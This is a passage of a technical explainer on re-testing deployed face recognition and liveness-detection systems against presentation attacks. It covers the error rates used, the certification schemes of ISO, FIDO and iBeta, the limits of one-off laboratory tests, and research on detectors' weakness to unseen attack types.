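# Re-testing Face Recognition Systems with Attack Presentations After Deployment

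## Face recognition, presentation attacks and the error rates used

A face recognition system compares an image of a face with one or more stored images and scores how similar they are. Phones use it to unlock, banks use it to check remote customers, border agencies use it at automatic gates, and casinos and public authorities use it to find people on a watchlist. Someone can try to fool such a system by holding up a photo of another person, wearing a mask, or otherwise changing what the camera sees. This is called a presentation attack. *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the testing standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines it as a presentation to the capture device with the goal of interfering with how the system operates.

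Many products therefore include presentation attack detection (PAD), which judges whether the camera is seeing a live person or an object. Vendors usually sell it as liveness detection. Laboratories tend to test it against a set of attacks once, before the product goes on sale. Attackers, software and surroundings keep changing after that, so an operator who wants to know how well the system currently detects attacks has to repeat them.

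### One selfie check, step by step

When a customer opens a bank account from home, for example, the bank's app first gets a trusted picture of the person's face from an identity document, either by photographing the page or by reading the digital image from the document's chip. The customer then takes a selfie. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) divides such a service into three subsystems, for document validation, face comparison and presentation attack detection (PAD).

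The app first captures a selfie. It may check that the face is centred and large enough, and it may ask for another try if the room is too dark. PAD then gives the selfie a score. Passive PAD uses only the image or video the camera has already taken, while active PAD asks the customer to do something, such as blink or turn their head. PAD can also use signals from extra sensors on some phones, such as near-infrared. Meanwhile, the matcher compares the selfie with the document photo and produces its own similarity score.

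Neither score is a decision yet. Each one goes up against a threshold, a cut-off that the vendor or operator has chosen, and the system normally accepts the customer only if both scores fall on the right side. (Some products run PAD before the matcher and some run them together. The logic is the same.)

The FIDO Alliance, an industry body, certifies login and identity-check products under its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). The vendor sets the thresholds, and nobody may change them during a test. The rules also distinguish an attempt, which is one try at capturing and comparing a face, from a transaction, which runs until the system accepts or rejects and may include several attempts. An attacker who gets three attempts per transaction is more likely to succeed than one who gets a single attempt, so the error rate per transaction differs from the rate per attempt.

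### Being taken for someone else, or for nobody

An attacker is either an impostor, who wants the system to accept them as another person, or a concealer, who wants the system not to recognise them.

Impersonation is the main concern where a match unlocks a phone, gives access to a bank account or building, or opens a border gate that compares a traveller with the photo in a passport. Concealment is the concern for watchlist cameras, where the system raises an alert only if it finds a match. Remote identity checks face both, because a person may also hide their identity to enrol again under a new name. ISO notes that concealment may also suit someone who is forced to unlock a device and wants it to reject them.

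The attacker's aim matters for testing because a detector that is good at catching one kind of attacker can be poor at catching the other. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested detection of the two kinds separately at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*. All 82 submitted algorithms had a function for detecting impersonation, and 27 also had one for detecting evasion, NIST's word for concealment. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine images, one algorithm missed 1% of flexible silicone masks as an impersonation detector and 60% as an evasion detector, on identical images. An operator who buys PAD for a watchlist camera based on an impersonation result may therefore get very little protection against evasion.

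### Artefacts, adversarial patterns and injection

Most presentation attacks use an artefact that imitates a face, such as a print, a screen or a mask. Testers group artefacts made by the same method into one species, regardless of whose face they show. For example, paper prints made the same way from photos of fifteen people count as one species.

An adversarial pattern is computed to make the matcher or PAD misjudge the attacker's own live face. Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Face De-Identification*, survey patterns on eyeglasses, hats, stickers and masks, some for evasion and some for impersonation. They point out that such a pattern has to remain effective despite distance, movement, lighting and the camera's own image processing, and that many early designs lost much of their effect under these conditions. A tester therefore has to put the pattern in front of the real camera, because a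 result computed on image files does not show whether it works against a system in use.

Clothing can carry an adversarial pattern or serve as an ordinary artefact. According to *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026), most known attacks with clothing and accessories rely on adversarial patterns, but more recent work has found leading face recognition systems highly vulnerable to T-shirts. A shirt that simply shows a face is an ordinary artefact, since it presents a second face to the camera and leaves the wearer's own unchanged.

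In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's image with another before the software extracts any features from it. The attacker presents nothing to the camera, which may capture an ordinary scene or no image at all. *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025) diagrams the whole processing chain, from capture through signal processing and matching to the decision, and marks nine points where an attacker could interfere. Presentation attacks enter at point 1, the camera, and injection attacks enter at point 2, the path between the camera and the processing software.

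Separate standards cover presentation attacks and injection attacks. ISO's testing standard covers only attacks at the capture device. The European Committee for Standardization published a specification for injection, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, in November 2024, which excludes presentation attack testing. NIST's evaluation also excluded injection. A system can therefore do very well against masks and prints while its resistance to injection is unknown, and vice versa. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reported that laboratories have begun to sell the two tests separately and that an ISO standard for injection should follow in 2027.

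### APCER, BPCER and IAPAR

Three error rates carry most of the results in this field. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) measures how often PAD lets attacks of one species through:

APCER = (attack presentations of the species that PAD classes as genuine) ÷ (all attack presentations of the species)

The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) measures how often PAD turns away honest users:

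BPCER = (genuine presentations that PAD classes as attacks) ÷ (all genuine presentations)

The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) concerns the whole system, PAD and matcher together:

IAPAR = (impersonation attacks of the species that the system accepts) ÷ (all impersonation attacks of the species)

Suppose a tester presents printed photos 150 times, one attempt each. PAD passes 12 of them, and the matcher accepts 9 of those 12, rejecting the other three because they are poor likenesses. APCER is 12/150, or 8%, and IAPAR is 9/150, or 6%. The difference comes from the matcher, so IAPAR can get worse without any change in PAD, for instance if an operator loosens the matcher's threshold to reduce complaints.

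IAPAR is easy to confuse with the false accept rate (FAR), which vendors quote much more often. FAR is the share of wrong people whom the system accepts when they make no effort to look like anyone else. The FIDO Alliance warns that it does not show how a product behaves under a dedicated attack. A system with a FAR of one in ten thousand could still accept every good mask.

IAPAR does not suit concealment, where the attacker wants not to be recognized. For watchlists and other identification systems, ISO defines a different rate, the share of concealment attacks of one species in which the attacker's own record is missing from the results.

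APCER and IAPAR each apply to one species at a time, because an average over species can hide a weakness to one of them. ISO gives the example of two systems that each face ten species. The first detects 90% of all attacks, but it catches every attack from nine species and none from the tenth. The second detects 85% of the attacks from each species. ISO considers the first system worse for security, because an attacker who learns about the tenth species can get in every time, unless something else keeps attackers from using that species.

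Testers also have to decide how to count cases where the software returns no answer. Ngan and colleagues counted every failure to process an image as a detected attack, which raises BPCER and lowers APCER. The FIDO Alliance likewise does not count a failure to acquire an image during an attack as an error. The choice is reasonable, but two test rounds that treat failures differently will produce different error rates even if the system behaves identically in both.

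### Moving the threshold

PAD's two errors are tied together by the threshold. Let s be the PAD score of an image, with a high score meaning genuine, and let τ be the threshold. Then, in the notation of *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026):

APCER(τ) = Pr(s ≥ τ | attack)

BPCER(τ) = Pr(s < τ | genuine)

Raising τ can only lower APCER or leave it alone, and it can only raise BPCER or leave it alone. (Ngan and colleagues score the other way round, with high meaning attack, so the directions swap.)

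In an invented example, ten genuine selfies score 0.97, 0.94, 0.93, 0.88, 0.85, 0.79, 0.74, 0.66, 0.63 and 0.45. Ten printed photos score 0.68, 0.58, 0.47, 0.44, 0.31, 0.27, 0.21, 0.15, 0.09 and 0.04.

| Threshold | Prints that pass | APCER | Selfies that fail | BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 20% | 1 | 10% |
| 0.60 | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0% | 3 | 30% |

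Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 stops one more print without rejecting any more genuine users, because no selfie happens to score between those values. Raising it from 0.60 to 0.70 stops the last print but rejects two more genuine users.

Real systems show the same trade-off on a larger scale. For one type of impersonation attack, which NIST did not name, the algorithm with the fewest misses let through 7% of attacks when its threshold held BPCER at 1%. To cut its misses to 1%, it had to reject 10.5% of genuine images. At a border with 10,000 honest travellers a day, that would send 1,050 of them to a staffed desk instead of 100. There was little trade-off for ordinary prints and screens, because the best algorithms missed none of them at a BPCER of 1%.

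Whether to prioritize a low APCER or a low BPCER depends on the use. Ngan and colleagues give automatic border gates as an example where BPCER should be kept low, since volumes are large and attacks presumably rare, and access to bank accounts as one where APCER should be kept low, since fraud there is expensive. An APCER means little without the BPCER at the same threshold, because a system can reach an APCER of zero by rejecting everybody. If an operator moves the threshold between two tests, the error rates will change even if the software has not.

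### Technology, scenario and operational tests

A technology test runs algorithms on a fixed collection of stored images. In NIST's evaluation, for example, every algorithm processed about 20,000 attack images and 21,000 genuine ones under the same conditions. Such tests are easy to repeat and allow fair comparisons between algorithms. They don't include a live camera or user, so they can't test active PAD or any PAD that relies on extra sensors. ISO adds that images from one device may not be suitable for testing another, since PAD often uses signals that an ordinary image file does not contain.

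In a scenario test, volunteers use the system in a simulated setting. In September 2024, Howard and colleagues had 634 paid volunteers take selfies on three smartphone models, then ran nine commercial passive PAD products on the images. The vendors had configured their products for a BPCER of 1%. Even in good office light, with staff guiding each capture, two of the nine exceeded 3% on at least one phone, so a vendor's configuration can miss its target on new people and devices. The study measured only BPCER and included no attacks. The FIDO Alliance requires scenario testing with attacks for certification, but it computes FAR afterwards from stored recordings of the volunteers' transactions, so one evaluation can combine live testing with testing on stored data.

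An operational test examines a system in use, with its own cameras, software versions, thresholds and lighting. Howard and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which the Center for Identification Technology Research tested providers of remote identity checks this way. Operational tests come closest to the conditions an attacker would face, but they cost more than tests on stored images and are harder to repeat exactly. Real traffic is also unlabelled. Testers cannot calculate an APCER from it unless they know which presentations were attacks, and the dependable way to know that is to stage the attacks.

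## What a one-off certification test establishes

Before a face recognition product goes on sale, the vendor can send it to an independent laboratory, where staff attack it with artefacts and count how often they succeed. Buyers usually see little more than a short letter about the result. How much they can conclude depends on which version the laboratory attacked, which artefacts it used, how many times it attacked, and what limit it applied to successful attacks.

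### What ISO sets and what it leaves open

The laboratories in this section all work to ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023). It covers how to measure PAD, report results and classify known attack types. Its scope excludes "overall system-level security or vulnerability assessment". A test under the standard can therefore show how often one species of attack instrument gets past one product's PAD, but not whether a bank's account opening is secure, since a fraudster might inject a video or forge the identity document instead.

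The standard also sets no attack levels and no pass mark. It defines attack potential as an attacker's capability given their knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation, and it defines an error rate for the most successful species at a given attack potential. Laboratories and certification schemes set the boundaries between levels and decide how many successful attacks to allow.

*ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh, 2024), the Czech edition of the standard, requires the evaluator to describe the product with all its settings, state how much they knew about its presentation attack detection (PAD), and say whether the attackers were impostors or concealers. The evaluator must also say whether they tested PAD alone, the full system including the matcher, or only the capture stage. At the capture stage, the tester can see whether the system takes a picture but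 cannot tell a liveness rejection from a rejection for poor image quality.

Evaluators must also use a representative set of artefacts, but ISO says that finding one could be impossible because attackers can choose from a large or indeterminate number of artefact species. Testers therefore cannot assume that error rates from one set apply to another. In practice the laboratory picks a set, describes it, and reports the results for that set.

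### One test from start to finish

*ISO/IEC 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Testing* (Singh, 2023) is a rare public account of a whole test. In April and May 2023, BixeLab, an Australian laboratory, tested BRYK.ID, an identity-check app that uses FaceTec's liveness software. BixeLab took the results from a test for FIDO certification, so the design follows the FIDO Alliance's rules.

Before testing, BixeLab settled on FaceTec server version 9.6.30, with one version of the app on two iPhones and another on a Samsung Galaxy S21+. On every test day, staff checked that the hardware, operating systems and software build had not changed since the day before. They tested only PAD, so the results are APCERs, not IAPARs.

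The FIDO Alliance sorts attack species into Levels A, B and C by how long an attack takes to prepare, how much skill and equipment it needs, and how hard it is to get suitable images of the victim. Level A takes a layman up to a day with ordinary equipment and a photo from social media. Level B takes someone proficient up to a week and may need a video of the victim or a high-quality photo. Level C, which includes silicone masks, takes experts longer. A certification test uses six Level A species, eight Level B species and none from Level C. For Level A, BixeLab chose four kinds of printed photo and photos on two kinds of screen. For Level B, it chose six kinds of video, animation or posed photo shown on screens, plus a paper mask and a fabric mask.

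The laboratory made one artefact of each species for each of 15 volunteers, 210 in all. FIDO requires it to check that each artefact is a usable likeness before the test. An operator then ran ten transactions with each artefact, making 150 attacks per species and 2,100 in total. BixeLab allowed up to five attempts per transaction at Level A and up to three at Level B.

The system accepted none of the 2,100 attacks, so the APCER was 0% for every species. For one species, video on a laptop screen, the system gave no response in ten of 150 presentations (6.67%). Singh reports these non-responses separately, and they do not raise the APCER.

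The part of the report on genuine users is less consistent. Singh gives a BPCER of 0%, based on 150 genuine presentations in the summary but 90 in the results table. The findings also refer to the product as "BRYK.ID-Demo version 1 (build number 12)", which does not match the version on the title page. These discrepancies probably make no difference to the attack results, but a buyer has to check that the report covers the version on offer, and the version mismatch makes that harder.

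### Where the levels and pass marks come from

Because ISO sets no pass mark, the meaning of "passed" depends on who ran the test. iBeta, a US laboratory that publishes many of the industry's test letters, has its own three levels. They resemble FIDO's Levels A and B but differ significantly.

| Scheme and level | What the testers may use | Attack success allowed |
|---|---|---|
| FIDO login devices, BioLevel 1 | Levels A and B | 15% for each species |
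| FIDO login devices, BioLevel 2 | Levels A and B | 7% for each species |
| FIDO remote identity checks | Levels A and B | 7% for each species and 4% overall |
| iBeta Level 1 | 8 hours, no expertise, materials up to $30 | 0% |
| iBeta Level 2 | 2 to 4 days, moderate expertise, materials up to $300 | 1% |
| iBeta Level 3 | Up to 7 days, significant expertise, hyper-realistic masks | 5% |

With 150 attacks per species, FIDO's 7% limit allows ten successful attacks and its 15% limit allows 22. For remote identity checks, the overall limit across 14 species is 84 successes out of 2,100 attacks. A product that let in ten attacks from each species would meet the limit for every species but fail overall with 140, while one that let in ten from each of eight species and none from the other six would pass with 80. Under iBeta's Level 1, a product fails if a single attack succeeds. The comparison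 is rough because FIDO's limits apply to IAPAR, while iBeta often measures APCER. The FIDO Alliance explains that vendors usually build to a stricter target than the limit because results vary from one test to the next.

The requirements have also changed. A 2018 draft of FIDO's requirements called for an IAPAR below 20% for most species and below 50% for all. FIDO introduced the 7% limit in 2020. In 2021 it added a lower tier with a 15% limit, raised the number of Level B species from six to eight and cut the number of volunteers from 25 to 15. In 2023 it added deepfake videos shown on a screen. iBeta at first set no limit on how many genuine users a product could reject. It later capped BPCER at 20%, then at 15%, with 10% for Level 3, and it reviews the cap every six months. Products that earned the same label in different years may therefore have passed quite different tests.

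Levels rate the attacker's effort, so passing at a higher level does not necessarily mean stronger protection. A cheap print may get past a system that catches an expensive mask. Biometric Update's *BixeLab clarifies levels in biometrics testing, launches compliance platform* reports that Somya Singh of BixeLab warned in the publication's webinar that a higher level does not mean a more dangerous artefact. Level 3 tests can also be small. Biometric Update's *Oz Forensics passes Level 3 biometric PAD evaluation by BixeLab* reports that the vendor Oz Forensics passed with no errors in 100 attacks, using four species of artefact that imitated five people. That test adds evidence about difficult masks but does not replace the much larger tests at lower levels.

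### Two errors in 390 attacks

A test with a few errors shows why the choice of denominator matters. BixeLab ran a Level 2 test on Neurotechnology's MegaMatcher, using six Level B attack species designed around 13 volunteers. According to Biometric Update's *From Alibaba to Zoloz, liveness confirmation crucial for biometrics providers*, the software made two errors in 390 attacks and one error in 65 genuine presentations. Neurotechnology announced that the software had blocked the "vast majority" of sophisticated attempts.

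Pooled over all six species, two errors in 390 attacks is 0.5%. The published figures do not show which species the errors came from. If BixeLab divided the attacks evenly, each species had 65. Two errors in the same species would then give it an APCER of 3.1% (2/65). One error in each of two species would give both of them 1.5%.

The difference could decide whether a product passes. A rate of 0.5% is below the 1% that iBeta allows at Level 2, while 3.1% is above it, though still within FIDO's 7%. The pooled rate also depends on how many easily detected species the tester includes. If BixeLab had added six kinds of printed photo, with 65 attacks each, and the software had caught them all, the pooled rate would have halved to 0.26%, while the rate for the weak species would have stayed at 3.1%. ISO's separate rate for each species keeps such a weakness visible.

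Even the rate for a single species is not a stable property of the product. According to ISO, an APCER above 0% proves only that the species can succeed. Another tester might get a higher or lower rate, and practice with the material and how it is presented could raise it. So the percentage matters less than which artefacts caused the two errors, and somebody should identify those artefacts and try them again.

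The genuine-user figure is even weaker, because its BPCER of 1.5% comes from one error in 65 presentations. Under a rule of thumb called the "Rule of 30", a tester needs at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. At a rate of 1.5%, that would take nearly 2,000 genuine presentations, and ISO recommends using more than the rule requires.

### Conformance letters and certificates

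After a test, iBeta gives the vendor a confirmation letter. Borgstrom's *Ghuangzhou Pixel Solutions PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2026) reports an APCER of 0% over 750 attacks on a named software version, running on an iPhone 15 Pro Max with iOS 26.1, and refers the reader to the final report for the BPCER. iBeta's *idwall PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2024) follows the same pattern, with 1,500 attacks over two phones. iBeta does not publish the final reports, as Biometric Update noted in *iBeta biometrics lab busy with 5 PAD tests, 1 for accuracy*. The letters therefore show that no attack succeeded, but not how many genuine users the product turned away, except that the share was within iBeta's cap.

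iBeta posts a letter only with the vendor's written consent. If a product is missing from its list, the vendor may have failed the test, kept the result private or never taken the test at all.

Vendors often call such a letter a certificate, and iBeta did too until an audit by its accrediting body in March 2019. iBeta now says that its results show conformance with ISO's testing and reporting requirements, and that this does not amount to certifying the product. ISO's conformance clause applies to the evaluation, which must follow the rules on planning, execution and reporting. "ISO 30107-3 compliant" on a vendor's website thus means that a laboratory used ISO's method and, usually, that the product stayed within that laboratory's own limit. Accreditation applies to the laboratory, not the product. Under the terms of BixeLab's report, the client may not use it to claim approval by NIST, whose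 programme accredits BixeLab.

A FIDO certificate means that an accredited laboratory tested the product, the FIDO Alliance reviewed the report, and the product met FIDO's published limits. A certificate may expire, and laboratories also offer shorter partial tests for updated versions, such as the 960 attacks in *VU Security Levels 1 and 2 Retest Confirmation Letter* (Borgstrom, 2026). Both certificates and letters describe the product as it was during the test. For example, *Attestation Letters*, the Swiss research institute Idiap's list of its own evaluations, marks two letters from 2022 as superseded by an evaluation in 2025.

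### What the laboratory holds constant

A laboratory keeps conditions fixed so that it can tell what caused an error. The result applies to that combination of conditions, so an operator has to check how closely its own system matches it.

The software version is the most obvious condition. iBeta stresses that a letter covers only the version it tested, not updates, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta expands biometric PAD compliance letter listing to help buyers*. But a version number may not identify the exact build tested. BixeLab tested MegaMatcher ID v2025.2. Neurotechnology's *Release notes for MegaMatcher ID 2025.x* (2026) list the first release of version 2025.2, which has a new Level 2 algorithm, under its own revision number and the date 3 March 2026. Someone who installs that release cannot tell from "2025.2" alone whether it is the build BixeLab attacked.

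The configuration tested matters just as much. For software that runs on ordinary phones, FIDO has the vendor supply a test environment separate from its commercial one. An operator may later change the vendor's threshold or connect the software to a different matcher. FIDO also recommends switching off the limit on repeated tries during the test, so an attacker may get more tries in the laboratory than against a remote identity service in use, which may allow no more than five transactions.

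A letter usually names one, two or three phone models, while a bank's customers own hundreds. ISO warns that even slight changes in hardware or software could make earlier measurements useless.

A certification test uses artefacts that the laboratory, and often the vendor, knew about on the test date. FIDO requires the laboratory to give the vendor the recipes, procedures and materials for the chosen species well in advance. This is fair to the vendor and helps it fix known weaknesses, but a real attacker gives no such notice. Four of the eight Level B species must suit the product's particular technology, which makes the test harder to pass with generic defences, but the vendor still sees these species in advance.

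Finally, a trained operator presents the artefacts in a controlled laboratory room, and volunteers pose for the photos used to make them. iBeta uses willing volunteers because the resulting artefacts are better than an attacker could make from stolen images, so in this respect its test is stricter than real life. ISO adds that another laboratory will not necessarily get the same error rates, even with a similar test.

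### Why test once, and how later testing differs

A one-off test is still useful because it gives a buyer evidence from someone other than the vendor. Under FIDO's rules for phone-based software, the laboratory has exclusive access to the product during the test and may not share the test images with the vendor, so the vendor cannot train on them.

A one-off test also lets an operator make some comparison between products that would be hard to make alone. The FIDO Alliance approves each laboratory's choice of species and checks that artefacts from different laboratories are roughly equivalent. Given ISO's warning about reproducibility, small differences between two products' error rates mean little, but a product that fails badly is probably worse than one that passes under the same test design.

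The test takes a modest amount of time for what it covers. FIDO recommends at most 30 seconds per transaction, so presenting 2,100 attacks takes at most about 17.5 hours, though making and checking the 210 artefacts adds a good deal to that. iBeta puts a Level 1 test of a full system at 48 hours. The vendor needs to test a given version only once, and every customer can then use the result. If each bank had to repeat the test before buying, many would presumably skip it.

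Post-deployment testing covers cases where the conditions of the certification test no longer match the system in use. It needs two sets of attacks: a fixed set, which testers repeat unchanged so that they can compare rounds, and a refreshed set, which they replace each round to reflect what attackers can now do.

| Feature | One-off test before sale | Testing after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this version stay within a limit? | Has this system's resistance changed? |
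| Software | One version, frozen during the test | The version running on the test day |
| Threshold | The vendor's choice | The operator's current setting |
| Devices | A few named models | The cameras or phones in actual use |
| Attacks | Species known before the test, often to the vendor as well | A fixed set and a refreshed set |
| Surroundings | Laboratory room | The place and lighting of normal use |
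| Pass mark | Set by the laboratory or scheme | Set by the operator, against earlier rounds |
| Tester | Accredited laboratory | The operator's staff or a laboratory it hires |
| Best comparison | Between products | Between dates for one system |

To use the laboratory result as a starting point for later rounds, an operator needs more detail than a letter contains, namely the number of successful attacks for each species, the exact build and the threshold. FIDO requires the laboratory to document the IAPAR for each species and to include the product's settings in its report. The laboratory may give that report only to the vendor and FIDO, but the vendor may pass it on, so it is best to ask the vendor for it before signing the contract.

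## New attacks against a system that has not changed

An operator who has the laboratory's results for each species can repeat the attacks a year later. If the software has not changed since the laboratory's test, the PAD algorithm will give the same image the same score, so repeating the attacks can look like a waste of money.

The objection holds only for the attacks in the original test. If testers present the same artefacts in the same way, with the same cameras, thresholds and lighting, the attacks will succeed as often as before, apart from chance variation. But attackers can use any artefact they can make or buy, and that selection grows.

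### Getting worse, or having a weakness discovered

Let p(i) be the share of attacks from species i that succeed against the frozen system. Let F be the species in the fixed set, and A(t) the species that people are able to use at time t. Then:

worst result in the fixed set = max p(i) over all i in F

best result open to an attacker at time t = max p(i) over all i in A(t)

Every p(i) is constant because the system has not changed. The first number does not depend on t, so it stays the same. The second is a maximum over A(t), which grows as people invent artefacts and rarely shrinks, so the maximum can stay the same or rise but will rarely fall.

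In a hypothetical example, a laboratory tests a door's face recognition system in 2024 with five species of attack instrument, and 2% of the attacks with each species get through. In 2026, a shop starts selling a mask that gets through 30% of the time. When the laboratory repeats its 2024 test, the result is still 2% for each species. The mask would also have got through 30% of the time in 2024 if it had been available, because the system has not changed.

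When a new attack succeeds against a system that has not changed, the weakness was there from the start. Robustness drift, a change over time in how often attacks succeed against a deployed system, can come from the discovery of such a weakness or from the system getting worse. The operator is exposed in both cases, but the remedies differ. If the system got worse, the operator can look for the update or setting that caused it and undo the change. Going back to an earlier version does not fix an original weakness, so the operator needs a new defense, such as a retrained algorithm, another sensor or a check by staff.

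The two cases also differ in which past transactions are suspect. If an update in March made the system worse, only the transactions since March are suspect. If a mask would have worked all along, the operator has to look back at least to when people first had such masks, and it may be that nobody knows when that was.

An attack can also become cheaper, and so more common, while its success rate stays the same. At an IAPAR of 3%, a system accepts about three impostors a year if there are 100 attempts, and about 300 if there are 10,000. Laboratory tests don't measure how many people will try an attack.

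### What a detector learns from known attacks

A PAD algorithm usually learns from images that people have labelled as genuine or as attacks. Training favours any feature that separates the two groups, even if it wouldn't help detect other attacks. *CPG-PAD* (2026) introduces a detector of the same name and extracts the visual features that separate genuine from attack images in CelebA-Spoof, a large public collection. Some are easy to recognise, such as fold lines in paper and holes cut for the eyes and mouth. These features are good evidence of a paper mask but don't help detect make-up.

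Other features have little to do with attacks. If most of a dataset's attack images come from one camera and most of its genuine images from another, the algorithm can score well by telling the cameras apart. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* warns that a cue that works within one dataset may reflect how the images were captured as much as the attack itself. *Domain Generalization for Face Anti-spoofing via Content-aware Composite Prompt Engineering* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same explanation for why detectors lose accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, which differ in cameras, surroundings and attack types.

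NIST's 2023 evaluation shows a similar dependence in commercial software, which apparently recognised prints partly by the things around them. NIST's images of prints and tablets usually showed the edge of the object and the attacker's hands. When NIST tested a zoomed-in version without these, error rates rose for all the algorithms. Four impersonation detectors had missed none of the ordinary images at a BPCER of 1%. At the same BPCER, they missed 0.5%, 1.1%, 2.8% and about 6% or more of the zoomed-in ones.

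Training a detector only on live faces is one way to avoid overfitting to known attacks, since any artefact should then look unusual. *SLIP* (Huang, Chong and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, using written descriptions of covered faces in place of attack images. In the first protocol of its benchmark, the detector missed 12.4% of attacks and rejected 16.8% of genuine faces. The average of the two errors was 14.6%, against 23.5% to 47.0% for five earlier detectors trained only on live faces. That is a large improvement, but few banks could turn away one genuine customer in six. Most products are therefore presumably still trained on known attacks and have to cope with unknown ones.

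### Miss rates by attack type at NIST in 2023

Ngan and colleagues provide the broadest public comparison of how one generation of software handled different attacks. Forty-five developers submitted algorithms in January and February 2023. NIST did not share the images or tell developers which attack types it would use, but all the types were publicly documented, so developers could have prepared for them. The table shows, for each type, the lowest APCER that any algorithm reached with BPCER at 1%. The best algorithm often differs from row to row.

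| Attack type | Best impersonation detector | Best evasion detector |
|---|---|---|
| Photo print or screen | 0% | 0.9% |
| Photo print or screen, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Protective face mask | Not tested | 0% |
| Unnamed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Unnamed type 2 | Not tested | 12% |
| Unnamed type 4 | 13% | 62% |
| Unnamed type 5 | Not tested | 0% |
| Unnamed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |
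| Unnamed type 9 | Not tested | 5.2% |

NIST named only the attack types that several developers detected well, so the hardest ones are unnamed. Some rows are based on few images. Type 2 had only 105, so its 12% figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

No algorithm was best against every type of attack. The impersonation detector that missed only 1.2% of type 7 attacks missed 18% of type 1, and the one that caught every silicone mask missed 19% of type 4. An operator who chose either for its best result would have missed many attacks of another type. NIST also added the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms, and the combination beat the best single algorithm in every impersonation category. This suggests that the algorithms had learned to detect partly different traces of an attack.

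These figures describe prototypes from early 2023, and detectors have improved considerably since. The later study by Howard and colleagues included no attacks, so it does not update the table. More recent error rates by attack type come mainly from tests of academic detectors on public datasets.

### Leaving an attack type out of training

Researchers can simulate a new attack by leaving one attack type out of the training data and then testing on it. The public dataset SiW-Mv2 has 14 attack types, so a full experiment requires training the detector 14 times, each time on 13 types, and testing it on the one left out. The usual measure is the half total error rate (HTER), the average of APCER and BPCER.

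The table compares a 2022 baseline with two 2026 detectors, CPG-PAD and CP-JEPA. CP-JEPA is the detector in *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection*. Both 2026 detectors start from CLIP, a general model already trained on a large number of captioned images.

| Type left out of training | 2022 baseline | CP-JEPA | CPG-PAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicone mask | 9.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
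| Half mask | 8.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Print | 9.6% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Replay on a screen | 17.9% | 9.2% | 2.6% |
| "Funny Eye" covering | 29.5% | 11.6% | 4.5% |
| Cosmetic make-up | 10.9% | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| Make-up to hide identity | 1.3% | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Average of all 14 types | 9.4% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

The average errors fell by roughly two thirds and nine tenths, and a detector can now catch most silicone masks without having seen one in training. But while CP-JEPA was better than the baseline on average, it was almost ten times worse on make-up that hides the wearer's identity. A low average error therefore does not guarantee a low error on the next new attack.

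A system with a low HTER can also perform poorly in use. CPG-PAD's HTER on the "Funny Eye" covering was only 4.5%, but to miss no more than 1% of those attacks it would have had to reject 57% of genuine faces. At the same limit, it would have had to reject 23% of genuine faces for cosmetic make-up and 7% for replays.

These experiments probably understate the detectors' errors. For HTER, *CPG-PAD* sets the threshold using the test scores themselves, and notes that this may make the results optimistic. The effect may be small, since fixing the threshold beforehand in a separate experiment on four other datasets raised the average error only from 2.1% to 2.3%. But an operator has no examples of an unknown attack to use in choosing a threshold. Commercial products also use different software trained on private data, and could do better or worse.

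Tests across datasets show that even familiar attacks can become hard to detect when the equipment changes. CP-JEPA was tested on four older collections of printed-photo and screen attacks. Its HTER averaged 3.7% when it was trained on three collections and tested on the fourth. When it was trained on only one and tested on each of the others, HTER averaged 11.4%, and the 12 results ranged from 4.6% to 20.1%. When trained on three collections and tested on the much larger CelebA-Spoof, it missed 11.3% of attacks and rejected 10.2% of genuine faces. *Deep Learning Models for Robust Facial Liveness Detection* (2025) likewise concludes that detectors can approach zero error within one dataset, but that transfer to another remains hard.

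Adding CelebA-Spoof to the three older training collections made the training data more varied and cut CP-JEPA's average error from 3.7% to 2.4%. Vendors retrain on new attacks for this reason, but a retrained algorithm is a changed system and needs its own test. The developers also used labelled examples from the target dataset to decide which version of the algorithm to keep, and a deployed product would not have that help.

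Extra sensors are another option, though not for a bank that receives only an ordinary selfie. *FMA-Net* (2026) describes a detector that uses several kinds of image. On one dataset, its average error, again the mean of the two error types, was 0.4% for flexible masks and zero for prints and head masks, all unseen in training. On another dataset, its error averaged 3.2% over nine unseen attack types, including tattoos, make-up and partial paper glasses.

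A frozen system also misses improvements in detection. In one experiment, which trained methods on two older datasets and tested them on two others, a method from 2020 had an average error of 34%, compared with 5.3% for CP-JEPA and 2.5% for CPG-PAD. Attackers can use artefacts from 2026 against a product frozen in 2020.

### Cheaper masks and printed shirts

Masks used to be mostly either paper ones that anyone could make or silicone ones that took skill and money. In *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) tested stretchy nylon masks, which fall in between. They bought 28 from an online seller, each printed with a person's face, and used an iPhone 11 Pro to film 25 volunteers and three mannequins wearing them on the face or the back of the head. Taking five frames from each short video gave them 51,218 attack images. They also had 3,760 genuine images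 of 100 people.

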